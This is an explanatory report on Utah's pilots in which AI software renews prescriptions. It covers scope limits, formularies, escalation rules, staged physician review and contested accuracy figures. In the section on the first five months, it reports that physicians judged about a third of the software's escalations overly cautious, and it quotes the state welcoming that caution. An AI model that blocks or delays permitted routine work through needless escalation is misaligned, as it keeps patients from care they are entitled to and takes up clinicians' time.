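# How limits were set when medical decisions were handed to autonomous software

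## What does it mean to hand a medical decision to software?

Most medical software advises. It warns of a drug interaction or marks a suspicious patch on a scan, and a doctor, nurse or pharmacist then decides what to do. In a few narrow areas, the software itself decides. Implanted defibrillators shock hearts out of dangerous rhythms with no clinician present, and insulin pumps adjust doses through the night. Since October 2025, Utah has allowed a chatbot run by the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions.

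An autonomous decision is a decision by software that takes effect before any clinician has approved it for that particular case. For example, a doctor who prescribes an automated insulin pump has approved the pump, and may have chosen its settings, but doesn't approve each dose before the pump delivers it, so each dose is an autonomous decision. Decision support is software that advises a clinician, who then decides.

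### One refill request, handled two ways

Suppose a woman has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for years, and asks her clinic for a renewal when her prescription runs out. The clinic's software pulls up her record, checks lisinopril against her other drugs, drafts a 90-day renewal and puts it in a queue. A clinician reads the draft and signs, changes or rejects it. The software is decision support because nothing reaches the pharmacy without the clinician's signature.

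The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how software can renew a prescription. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle. The software compares the photograph with prescription records from Surescripts, a national data network. It then asks what she takes the drug for, whether it works, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes and what has changed in her health. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the software sends the renewal straight to her pharmacy.

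The same program could support a physician's decisions or make decisions autonomously, and under the Utah agreement it is meant to do both in turn. For the first group of patients, a physician reviews each prescription renewal before it goes out, and for the next group only afterwards. With the second group the program is making decisions autonomously, even though its code need not change. Later review can still expose a pattern of errors, but the patient may have taken the pills by then.

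The American Medical Association maintains the codes that US doctors use for billing. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, divides "autonomous" software into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician must accept or reject it. At Level II, a clinician gets a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues unless a clinician steps in. Despite its label, Level I is decision support, because nothing happens until a clinician acts. Levels II and III both allow autonomous decisions, because the software can act without a clinician's approval as long as no clinician objects.

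Software can effectively make a medical decision even when a clinician signs off on it. Under the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device, but only if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and devices, interprets that condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Exempt software must not be intended to "replace or direct" the clinician's judgment, and software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. These limits reflect concern about automation bias, the tendency of a human reviewer to accept what the software proposes. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission,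 where the clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes covering clinicians who approve refills with little individual review of recent laboratory results or vital signs, though it notes that precise national data are limited. A clinician who works quickly through a refill queue has formally decided every case, but only measurement can show how much protection those signatures give.

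### The parts of a delegation

Anyone who delegates a medical decision has to settle seven things, and each still applies if it is left unstated. The seven for the Utah refill are listed below.

- The task is to renew an existing prescription. Starting a drug or changing a treatment plan is a different task, and the agreement excludes it.
- The eligible patients are Utah residents whose identity and earlier prescription the software can verify.
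- The information the software can see consists mainly of the photograph, the prescription record and the patient's own answers.
- The actions it may take are renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only for drugs on the formulary, the list of drugs that a service is allowed to prescribe or renew.
- The escalation rules state when a case passes from the software to a human. A newer prescription with a different dose triggers escalation automatically. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for it.
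- The checking can come before the action, after it, or on a sample of cases. A programme that moves through those steps in turn uses staged release. One common measure is concordance, the share of cases in which a reviewing clinician agrees with the software.
- The power to stop it exists at two levels. A pharmacist can send a single renewal to a physician, while the state office or the company can end the whole agreement at any time and for any reason.

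A scope limit is a rule about patients, information or actions. These limits depend on one another, and information is probably the easiest to neglect. A prescription record shows what a pharmacy dispensed but, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out, it does not reliably show whether the patient's kidneys have since weakened or whether a hospital told her last month to stop the drug. The software can ask her, but she may not know. No escalation rule can respond to a fact the software doesn't have, so whoever sets the limits has to compensate with other limits, perhaps a shorter list of drugs or a compulsory visit to a doctor.

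People's power to stop a decision also depends on how quickly the software acts. A pharmacist has time to question a prescription renewal, but a defibrillator delivers its shock too quickly for anyone to intervene, so nearly all of its limits have to be set in advance.

### Human precedents

Medicine delegated decisions in this way long before software could make them. Under a standing order, a nurse can vaccinate anyone who meets written criteria, even if no doctor has seen them. Under a nurse protocol for continuing care, a nurse adjusts a drug within set bounds according to a test result, and calls a doctor when the result falls outside them.

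The closest precedent for the refill is the pharmacist's emergency supply. Utah's rules let a pharmacist refill a prescription without the prescriber's authorisation if the patient is currently using the drug, the prescription is on file at that pharmacy and the drug is not a controlled substance (one the law restricts because of its potential for abuse). The pharmacist may supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. These rules also define which patients are eligible, restrict the source of information and cap what can be done. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, most states allow similar refills, and only Arizona and Oklahoma limit them to declared emergencies.

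The office uses this precedent to argue that renewing prescriptions on limited information is already normal, but it admits that the comparison fails in two ways. The pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember her, which a text exchange with software does not reproduce. An emergency refill is also a stopgap, whereas Doctronic's service is for the long-term management of chronic disease, where outdated information about the patient does the most harm. The precedents therefore support deciding by written rule, but they are weaker evidence that a rule written for a pharmacist will be safe when software applies it, because some of the safety may have come from things the pharmacist noticed that the rule didn't mention.

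### Two legal routes

A company that wants its software to decide can ask a regulator to authorise it as a medical device. The decision-support exemption does not apply because it covers only recommendations to health professionals. The FDA authorises a device for stated indications for use, which specify the patients, setting and purpose for which the company may offer it. These indications are scope limits with legal force. FDA guidance describes how a general use can be narrowed to a specific one by function, target population, organ or disease, among other things. For example, an indication for adults with diabetes does not extend to children.

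The other route is through licensing law. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026, Associated Press) reports that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Software holds no licence, so Utah uses a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that suspends enforcement of named rules for one company's AI for a limited time. Doctronic's agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. While it is in force, the state's licensing division promises not to act against the company for unlicensed prescribing, provided that the software keeps to the agreed terms. All other laws still apply, and patients can still sue if the software harms them.

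The Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation eligibility requirements*, as they stood in 2025, call for a trial whose scale, scope and duration reflect its risks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps from first conversation to signature, including a review by outside clinical and technical experts and a demonstration in which officials try to make the product fail. Monthly reports follow. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Arizona and Texas have set up their own AI sandboxes, and Wyoming is preparing one.

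The routes differ most in when companies gather the evidence. A device maker normally has to satisfy the regulator before selling the product. A company in Utah's programme gathers much of its evidence from patients who are already using the service, so the end date and the staged release matter in practice. It is still disputed how far a state's promise can protect software that federal law may also treat as a device.

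### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Companies and regulators use a few standard measures to describe how accurately software distinguishes sick people from healthy ones. Suppose 1,000 people take a test for a disease that 100 of them have. The software flags some for a doctor and clears the rest.

| | Have the disease | Free of the disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
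| Cleared | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not have the condition, here 720 of 730, or 98.6%, so about one cleared person in 73 has it.

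If the same software tests 1,000 people of whom only 10 have the disease, its sensitivity is still 90%, so it catches nine and misses one. Its specificity is still 80%, so it clears 792 of the 990 healthy people. Of the 793 people it clears, 792 are healthy, which gives a negative predictive value of 99.9%. That figure rose because fewer of the people tested have the disease. The software is no better than before and still misses one sick person in ten.

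In general, for a disease that affects a share *p* of those tested:

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − *p*) ÷ [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*]

As *p* shrinks, so does the second term in the brackets, and the result approaches 100% for almost any software. A program that cleared everybody without examining them would score 99% in the second group. A high negative predictive value therefore means little unless one also knows the software's sensitivity and how common the disease was among the people tested.

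This matters most for rule-out, where software closes only the cases it judges normal and humans see all the rest. Limiting the software to low-risk patients will raise its negative predictive value. That can be a sound reason for the limit, since fewer people are harmed by a wrong all-clear. But the value depends on the patients as well as the software, and it will fall if the eligible group is later widened to include sicker people. In a low-risk group, a larger share of the people flagged are also healthy. In the second example, the software flags 207 people for a doctor, and 198 of them are healthy.

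### Some delegations and their limits

Regulators have allowed software to act alone since at least the 1980s, usually for one small task at a time. The Doctronic entry in the table is based on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

| Software | Year authorised | What it decides | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implantable defibrillator | 1985 (US) | When to shock a dangerous heart rhythm | Treat rhythms outside its detection settings |
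| Sedasys sedation system | 2013 (US) | When to reduce or stop the sedative propofol during an endoscopy | Take a patient beyond moderate sedation |
| MiniMed 670G insulin pump | 2016 (US) | How much background insulin to give | Cover a meal that the user has not entered |
| IDx-DR eye screening | 2018 (US) | Whether an adult with diabetes needs referral for retinal damage | Screen people who already have that diagnosis |
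| ChestLink X-ray reporting | 2022 (EU) | Which chest X-rays to report as normal | Report an X-ray with a suspected abnormality |
| Doctronic renewals | 2025 (Utah) | Whether to renew an existing prescription | Start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance |

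## How did Utah decide which prescriptions an AI may renew?

Two state officials and Doctronic's chief executive signed the renewal agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, and the Utah Department of Commerce announced it on 6 January 2026. Most of the clinical safeguards came from the company, whose proposal the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy attached to the contract and made binding. The text still reads like a sales pitch in places, with phrases such as "robust safety net" and "multiple layers of oversight", and it is often vague where a regulator would want a number.

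### Why renewals came first

Doctronic proposed refills because they take clinicians a lot of time and because its existing chatbot could already do similar work. It argued that a routine refill carries less risk than most medical encounters and so deserves lighter regulation. As evidence, it cited a study comparing its software with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The software's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Two of Doctronic's leaders co-wrote the study. A bigger problem is that the study tested the software on urgent complaints. It did not measure whether the software notices when a drug that once suited a patient no longer does, which is necessary for safe renewal.

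State officials say in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* that they began with refills because the task is limited and its safety requirements are easy to state. They also say that, as a general rule, they are less willing to allow a trial the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm would be to undo. By that rule, the choice of drugs matters as much as the choice of task, since mistakenly renewing a heart-rhythm drug can kill a patient, while the same mistake with an allergy tablet rarely does much damage.

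### One request, step by step

When the woman who needs more lisinopril asks for a renewal, the service must tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and how to complain to the state. She must acknowledge this before continuing. She also opens a free account, and an outside company verifies her identity to a federal standard for remote checks. This stops anyone from using several accounts to collect several refills.

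She then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and compares the name on the label with her verified identity. If it cannot read the label or match the name, it ends the request and gives her an email address for technical support. The agreement does not provide for sending the case to a physician at this point, so a patient with a torn label has to think to ask for one.

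If the photograph passes, the software checks Surescripts, and a newer prescription with a different dose sends her case to a provider licensed in Utah. Otherwise the software takes a medical history in eight parts:

1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and route
2. the condition it treats
3. whether it is working
4. new side effects or changes in her response to it
5. interactions with her other drugs and supplements
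6. recent changes in her health, including whether she has had the laboratory tests she was due
7. allergies
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition

A careful doctor might ask the same questions, but nearly all the answers come from the patient. For the sixth part, for example, the patient can report that she had a blood test, but the agreement does not require the software to see the result. Doctors order these tests from time to time because lisinopril can raise potassium and affect the kidneys.

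The software then applies "evidence-based clinical guidelines" to decide. The agreement does not name the guidelines or give any blood-pressure reading, symptom or drug interaction that would rule out a renewal. If the software approves the request, it sends her pharmacy a prescription marked as AI-generated and keeps a log of each step.

### What the software may renew

The software may renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not prescribe new drugs, change doses or renew controlled substances. Anyone with the pharmacy records could check whether it had stayed within these basic limits. Two further limits are much looser because the contract gives no figure for either. The number of renewals depends on the "accepted standard of care" for each drug, and a patient may have only a "limited number" before seeing a clinician in person or by video.

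The agreement also sets few conditions on patients. They must live in Utah and have a verifiable prescription, but there is no minimum age, no excluded diagnosis and no rule on pregnancy. The agreement therefore relies on the formulary to exclude most of the risky cases.

The formulary attached to the contract has 192 entries. Each lists a drug's generic name, one or two conditions it treats and a broad class such as "Cardiovascular". The entries include no doses or strengths, and only the one for a lidocaine patch specifies the drug's form. The drugs range from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, diabetes drugs and anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding.

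Doctronic drew up the list, aiming to cover the drugs that Utah clinicians prescribe most often, and had its own clinicians review it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, several doctors and pharmacists licensed in Utah then reviewed it with the state's licensing division. They recommended removing several higher-risk drugs, and Doctronic did so before launch. The office does not name the reviewers or the removed drugs, so outsiders cannot tell from the final list what standard the reviewers applied.

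The medical licensing board had a smaller part. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the pilot had incorporated many of their suggestions. They said they had explained this to the board in March 2026, five months after the signing, and promised to involve the board more in future.

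### Testing the list against the state's rule

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its May 2026 memorandum that the formulary excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Of these four exclusions, the agreement contains only the ban on controlled substances. The other three describe the formulary, and that description is only partly accurate.

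The formulary does exclude antibiotics, but it includes medroxyprogesterone for contraception, and the contraceptive form is an injection. More of the listed drugs conflict with the exclusion of drugs that need laboratory monitoring. Levothyroxine, which replaces thyroid hormone, is on the list, although doctors set its dose by a blood test that they usually repeat every year. The list also includes apixaban, an anticoagulant whose safe use depends partly on how well the kidneys work. Metformin, seven other diabetes drugs and five statins are listed too, although the memorandum itself explains why kidney tests matter for metformin, liver tests for statins and blood-sugar tests for diabetes treatment.

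The office may have meant only drugs that are dangerous without frequent blood tests, which would make its claim partly true. The list leaves out warfarin, lithium, digoxin and methotrexate, which all fit that description. Apixaban's inclusion would also fit this reading, since doctors often choose it to spare patients the regular clotting tests that warfarin requires. Levothyroxine's inclusion is still harder to defend, because the blood test is the main way to tell whether the dose is right.

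Even a strict ban on drugs that need laboratory monitoring could have allowed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The drug can also cause dangerous rhythms, especially in people with damaged hearts. The usual safety check is an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity and is not a laboratory test.

Other entries fit badly with the rest of the contract. One headache remedy contains butalbital, a habit-forming barbiturate. Federal law has exempted this combination from the controls on other butalbital products, so a ban on controlled substances could leave it on the list, but it is a poor fit for a list meant for drugs with low potential for abuse. The list also includes ketorolac, a strong painkiller, under "Inflammation/Pain". US labelling limits treatment with ketorolac tablets to five days, but the shortest renewal the software can issue is 30 days.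 A reviewer who checked the drug list and the permitted quantities separately could easily miss that conflict.

Despite these mismatches, the office relied on its description of the list when it answered critics who wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record before renewing anything. It said this would add little safety because the formulary already excluded the drugs for which a record matters most. Yet the same memorandum proposed that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel should have current laboratory results on file before a renewal. If those drugs need recent results, the formulary still included drugs for which records matter. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital.

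### When the software had to call a doctor

The agreement requires the software to refer a case to a physician when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds", when it detects conflicting information, or when the patient's condition suggests a drug-related complication. Another passage also requires referral for cases that fall outside established guidelines or raise safety concerns.

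The contract does not define the thresholds. If the woman on lisinopril mentions that she felt faint twice last week, a doctor might suspect that her blood pressure is now too low. The software might class this as a complication and escalate, or class it as a mild side effect and renew. A state auditor who found the renewal in the log might think it unwise, but would struggle to show that it broke the agreement. Doctronic also promised that urgent cases would get "immediate physician attention", but did not specify which cases are urgent or give a response time. The only automatic trigger with a precise test is a newer prescription in the Surescripts record.

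Loose wording can cover symptoms that a fixed list would miss because nobody foresaw them, and Doctronic may have more detailed rules inside its software. But loose wording also leaves the software to decide when its own judgment is inadequate. The known dangers for each class of drug could have been listed, with the general wording kept to cover anything else.

The routes that start with a patient or a pharmacist are clearer. Either can call in a physician, and the service must show patients that option throughout.

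### The three phases

For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. In both phases, they also assess whether the software took an accurate history, screened properly for drug interactions and reasoned well about symptoms. After that, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system. The contract does not require these physicians to be independent of Doctronic.

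The signed contract had physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients, after which the software could leave the first phase. Much of the press instead reported that physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would have meant 2,250 checks across the formulary's nine classes. The formulary has 192 entries, and many of the 250 patients would probably take the same few common drugs. The software could therefore begin renewing a rarer drug on its own without a physician ever having checked one of its renewals of that drug.

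The state later amended the agreement, which now requires 250 prescriptions within a medication group before that group can advance, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. The press version is close to this current rule, though it was wrong about the original one.

The contract also names the measures that Doctronic must report in each phase:

| Phase | Measures added |
|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Share of eligible requests approved without modification; concordance with physicians; share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy successfully |
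| Next 1,000 patients | How often patients ask for a physician; how often pharmacists do |
| Ongoing sampling | Patient satisfaction; time from request to pharmacy |

The contract sets no target for any of these measures, so 80% concordance would satisfy its wording as well as 99% would. Some of the measures are also hard to interpret without a target. A high approval rate could mean that the patients were suitable or that the software approved requests too readily. A low rate of pharmacist referrals could mean that the prescriptions were good or that pharmacists were too busy to refer them. The monthly reports must give agreement rates separately for approvals and refusals. This helps because software that approved everything would score well on a combined rate if nearly every request deserved approval.

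In their April 2026 letter, officials at the Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board that Doctronic had to demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase could start, and that each disagreement between the software and a physician receives a further review and a risk rating. Both conditions are sensible, but neither appears in the signed contract. Officials could still insist on them, because the contract lets the state office impose extra safeguards or end the trial at any time. But with no pass marks set, officials had discretion over whether the trial advanced, and neither the company nor the public could know beforehand what result would count as failure.

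The agreement also does not address new versions of the software. Doctronic planned to improve its system continuously, including by training it on clinical outcomes. The agreement does not require the software to return to the first phase after a major update, so the version that renews prescriptions on its own may differ from the one that physicians checked.

### The Legion agreement

In mid-March 2026, Utah signed a second agreement on AI prescription renewals, this one with Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic. The Utah Office of AI Policy summarizes the agreement, and TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) gives further terms from the full text. The stability conditions in the table below come from PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*.

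| Term | Doctronic, as signed in October 2025 | Legion, as reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 192 entries across nine classes | About 15 psychiatric maintenance drugs |
| Drugs excluded by rule | Controlled substances | Controlled substances, benzodiazepines, hypnotics, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate, clozapine, and any drug that needs new laboratory work or ECG monitoring for safe renewal |
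| Patients | Utah residents with a verified prescription | Stable patients in Utah with a psychiatrist's treatment plan and no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year |
| New drugs or dose changes | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Automatic escalation | Unspecified thresholds, conflicting information, possible complications | Suicidality or self-harm, signs of mania, pregnancy, severe side effects, worsening symptoms, identity or prescription mismatch |
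| Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| Pass mark | None | More than 98% concordance |
| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Pass mark | None | More than 99% concordance |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | Monthly random sample, plus audits after incidents |

The pass marks are the clearest improvement, because officials, the company and outsiders can all work out whether the software has passed. To exceed 98%, it can disagree with the reviewing clinician on at most four of the first 250 requests. To exceed 99%, it can disagree on at most nine of the next 1,000. But every disagreement still counts equally, whether the software was overcautious about a harmless side effect or missed a suicidal patient. The risk ratings that officials described for Doctronic would be a useful addition.

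The escalation rules can also be tested because they name specific red flags. If a patient mentions thoughts of self-harm and the software renews the prescription anyway, it has broken a written rule. The response time is less reassuring. The state promises immediate escalation, but TechRepublic reports that urgent reviews should reach a provider's queue within 24 business hours. That is three days if a working day is eight hours, and a clinician may not see the case until later.

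Legion's exclusion rule covers ECGs as well as laboratory work, so it would have excluded flecainide. But citalopram, one of Legion's permitted antidepressants, can disturb the heart's rhythm, and the FDA recommends ECG monitoring for some patients who take it. Whether a patient needs monitoring depends on their heart and other medicines, so the software would have to ask about these rather than rely on a list of drug names.

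Legion may have more information about its patients than Doctronic. Y Combinator's *Legion Health*, a profile in which the founders describe their product, promises a safety review based on the patient's medication and chart. But the clinic built its practice in Texas, so many Utah patients may arrive with no chart, or with one that Legion's software can't access.

### What the second contract learned from the first

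Experience with Doctronic may explain some of the differences between the two agreements, but not all of them. PYMNTS links Legion's phased oversight to Doctronic's early mishaps, but Doctronic's contract included the phases before it launched, and Legion's agreement reused the same figures of 250 and 1,000. Some of the new terms also follow from the field of medicine, since anyone writing rules for antidepressants would consider suicide and mania.

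Still, the drug lists suggest that the first contract left something out. TechRepublic names 13 of Legion's permitted drugs, and 11 of them, including sertraline, fluoxetine and bupropion, were already on Doctronic's list. Doctronic's agreement had no written requirement that a patient renewing sertraline be stable, and it named no trigger for suicidality or mania. Its general wording might well have covered a suicidal patient, but the second contract addressed that case explicitly. Sertraline's dangers were the same when the second contract was signed five months later, but this time the state wrote its rules around one group of patients and asked what could go wrong for them. Doing that for the 192 entries on Doctronic's list, which ranged from cough medicine to anticoagulants, would have taken a separate set of rules for each class of drug.

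The Utah Office of AI Policy now describes numeric agreement rates as a routine part of its clinical trials, and a company that misses one does not advance. Companies can propose their own benchmarks, but the office and the licensing agency must approve them, with advice from clinical reviewers. The office also writes its agreements with companies so that they gain nothing by escalating fewer cases. With only a required agreement rate, software under pressure to renew quickly could treat each escalation as a failure.

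The state justified Legion's trial by pointing to as many as 500,000 residents without adequate mental health care, but the trial's narrower limits require patients to already have a psychiatrist and a treatment plan. Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, argued in comments relayed by PYMNTS that the service would therefore not reach the people who need care most. He also warned that patients might stay on drugs for longer than necessary. The software cannot lower a dose, so unless it escalates the case, a renewal continues the treatment unchanged. The stability rule probably does make each renewal safer, but by selecting people who already have access to care. Legion could still save those patients time and free some of their psychiatrists' hours for others.

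Legion had not yet served any patients under its terms by the start of December 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, reported that the company planned to launch by the end of the year. Doctronic had been operating under a looser contract since January.

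## What happened once the AI renewals in Utah began?

Doctronic's service went live in January 2026, with a physician approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. About three months later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. No reported disagreement between the software and a physician was rated riskier than "minor-to-moderate". An outside security test found possible weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the office thought harm to ordinary users was unlikely.

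These reports are only mildly reassuring. If a drug slowly damages a patient's kidneys, she may not find out for months, and someone would then have to connect the damage to a refill and tell the state. The office also had no firm evidence that the service was doing any good, because most measures of benefit were due only in later phases, though it passed on anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and, in some cases, a more thorough medical history.

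### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results for the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

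The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, for reasons including complications and the need for new laboratory work. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Neither article gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. For every 1,000 cases, the percentages work out as follows:

| The software's decision | The physicians' view | Cases |
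|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician approved | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information; second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither physician approved | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

The first two rows together make up 97% of the recommended renewals, which is the figure Doctronic quotes in public. That figure depends on an unusual counting rule. When a physician asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case, and the renewal counted as appropriate if either approved it.

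Under this rule, a second opinion can only raise the score, because the second physician never reviews the renewals that the first one approved. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91 and queried nine. The second physician approved about six of those nine, which brought the total to 97.

Suppose instead that the second physician had read all 100 cases and was exactly as strict as the first. She would also have queried nine, the three that both physicians queried and six that her colleague had approved. Both would then have approved 85 cases and disagreed on 12. The software would score 97% if one approval is enough, 91% with a single reviewer and 85% if both must approve. A third physician reading the three cases that both had queried might have raised the 97% further.

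The rule has some basis, because asking for a laboratory result is different from finding that a renewal was wrong, and competent doctors differ about when to ask. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, states that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That is plausible, since the two physicians in the example agree on 88 cases out of 100. But the 97% is only the share of renewals that at least one of two company physicians was willing to approve. Doctronic has described this figure as agreement with human doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, and that description overstates the result.

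Even the 91% agreement rate means less than it seems to, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that a hospital had stopped her drug, the software and the physician could both approve the renewal, and the mistake would count as agreement. Automation bias could also have raised the figure, because the physicians were reviewing a recommendation rather than deciding from scratch.

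Doctronic had no pass mark to meet, but even its most favourable count was below the 98% that Legion's software must exceed.

Overly cautious escalations are a milder problem because they take up physicians' time and delay patients but don't give anyone an unsuitable drug. The state office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. Unless the tuned system is better at distinguishing needless escalations from warranted ones, it will also approve some of the 193 cases in every 1,000 that physicians thought they should see.

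### The record to September

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained data Doctronic had reported to the state. KUER, a Utah public radio station, published the data on 22 October 2026 under the headline "Utah's AI prescription pilot mindset is more tech bro than doctor, critics say". According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the figures, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the software completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the software and had safety concerns.

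The 13 disputed renewals are 0.6% of all 2,317 requests, but that rate is misleadingly low because it includes requests the software never tried to renew. They are at least 2.2% of completed renewals, of which there were fewer than 600. The right denominator is the number of renewals that physicians reviewed, which Nonalgorithmic does not give. That number could exceed 600 if the state's count of completed renewals leaves out those that physicians blocked. Still, 2.2% is close to the 3% of recommended renewals that neither physician approved in the first five months.

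In the first phase, a physician could stop a disputed renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so the 13 cases did not necessarily harm patients. If the rate stayed at 2.2% once the software worked alone, every 1,000 renewals would include about 22 that two physicians would have questioned.

The number of completed renewals is hard to reconcile with the May results. If the software had recommended renewal for 72% of the 2,317 requests, it would have made about 1,670 recommendations, nearly three times the number of renewals it completed. The two figures probably count different things. The 72% may cover only requests that reached a clinical decision, while the 2,317 may include requests from patients who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the formulary. Still, about three-quarters of requests did not end in a renewal by the software. That is little evidence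 about safety, but it weakens the claim that the service makes refills easier to get.

The low volume also kept most of the pilot in its first phase. In late April, Deseret News (2026) reported that the software had not reached 250 refills in each of its nine drug classes. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership. If only completed renewals count, fewer than 600 could have brought at most two classes to the required 250, so at least seven of the nine were still in the first phase at the end of September.

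Accounts of the second phase also differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample of cases in that phase. But the contract requires physicians to review every decision, and the state told the medical board in April that a clinician would review prescriptions soon after the software issued them.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately. The signatories complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, but their main objection was clinical. In their view, each refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or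 years.

Nonalgorithmic quotes Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, speaking for himself to the Associated Press. He said that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed, so a drug that was right at the last visit may no longer be right.

The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot. Its officials replied that a physician was reviewing every refill decision, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They pointed out that the board's role is advisory, and objected in a footnote that its members should have agreed such a letter in a public meeting. They also denied any financial interest in the outcome. They invited the board to examine rates of agreement and escalation, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists who could review them.

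The officials' argument held only for the first phase, when physicians checked every renewal. The board feared that software would renew prescriptions without a proper assessment. The agreement already planned for physicians to stop approving renewals in advance, and the pilot might no longer be safe after that.

In the first phase, the physicians could catch a poor recommendation, but they mostly read the software's notes, which is not the reassessment the board had in mind.

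A critic quoted in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) wanted the state to suspend and redesign the programme, partly because a rushed launch could damage public trust in AI. The state did neither, but Zach Boyd, director of its AI office, later told Fierce Healthcare that it had set up a joint working group with the medical board.

### Redrawing the limits drug by drug

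The memorandum that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy issued on 6 May 2026 partly addressed critics' concerns. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly named drugs that worried them. After consulting clinical experts, the office proposed new limits for those drugs.

| Drug | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and other drugs for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove from the formulary |
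| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Screening questions before every refill; a first supply of 30 days; current laboratory results on file; a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that |
| Short courses of steroids such as methylprednisolone and prednisone | No renewal by the software |
| Long-term prednisone | A physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
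| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill; a physician visit at day 90 |

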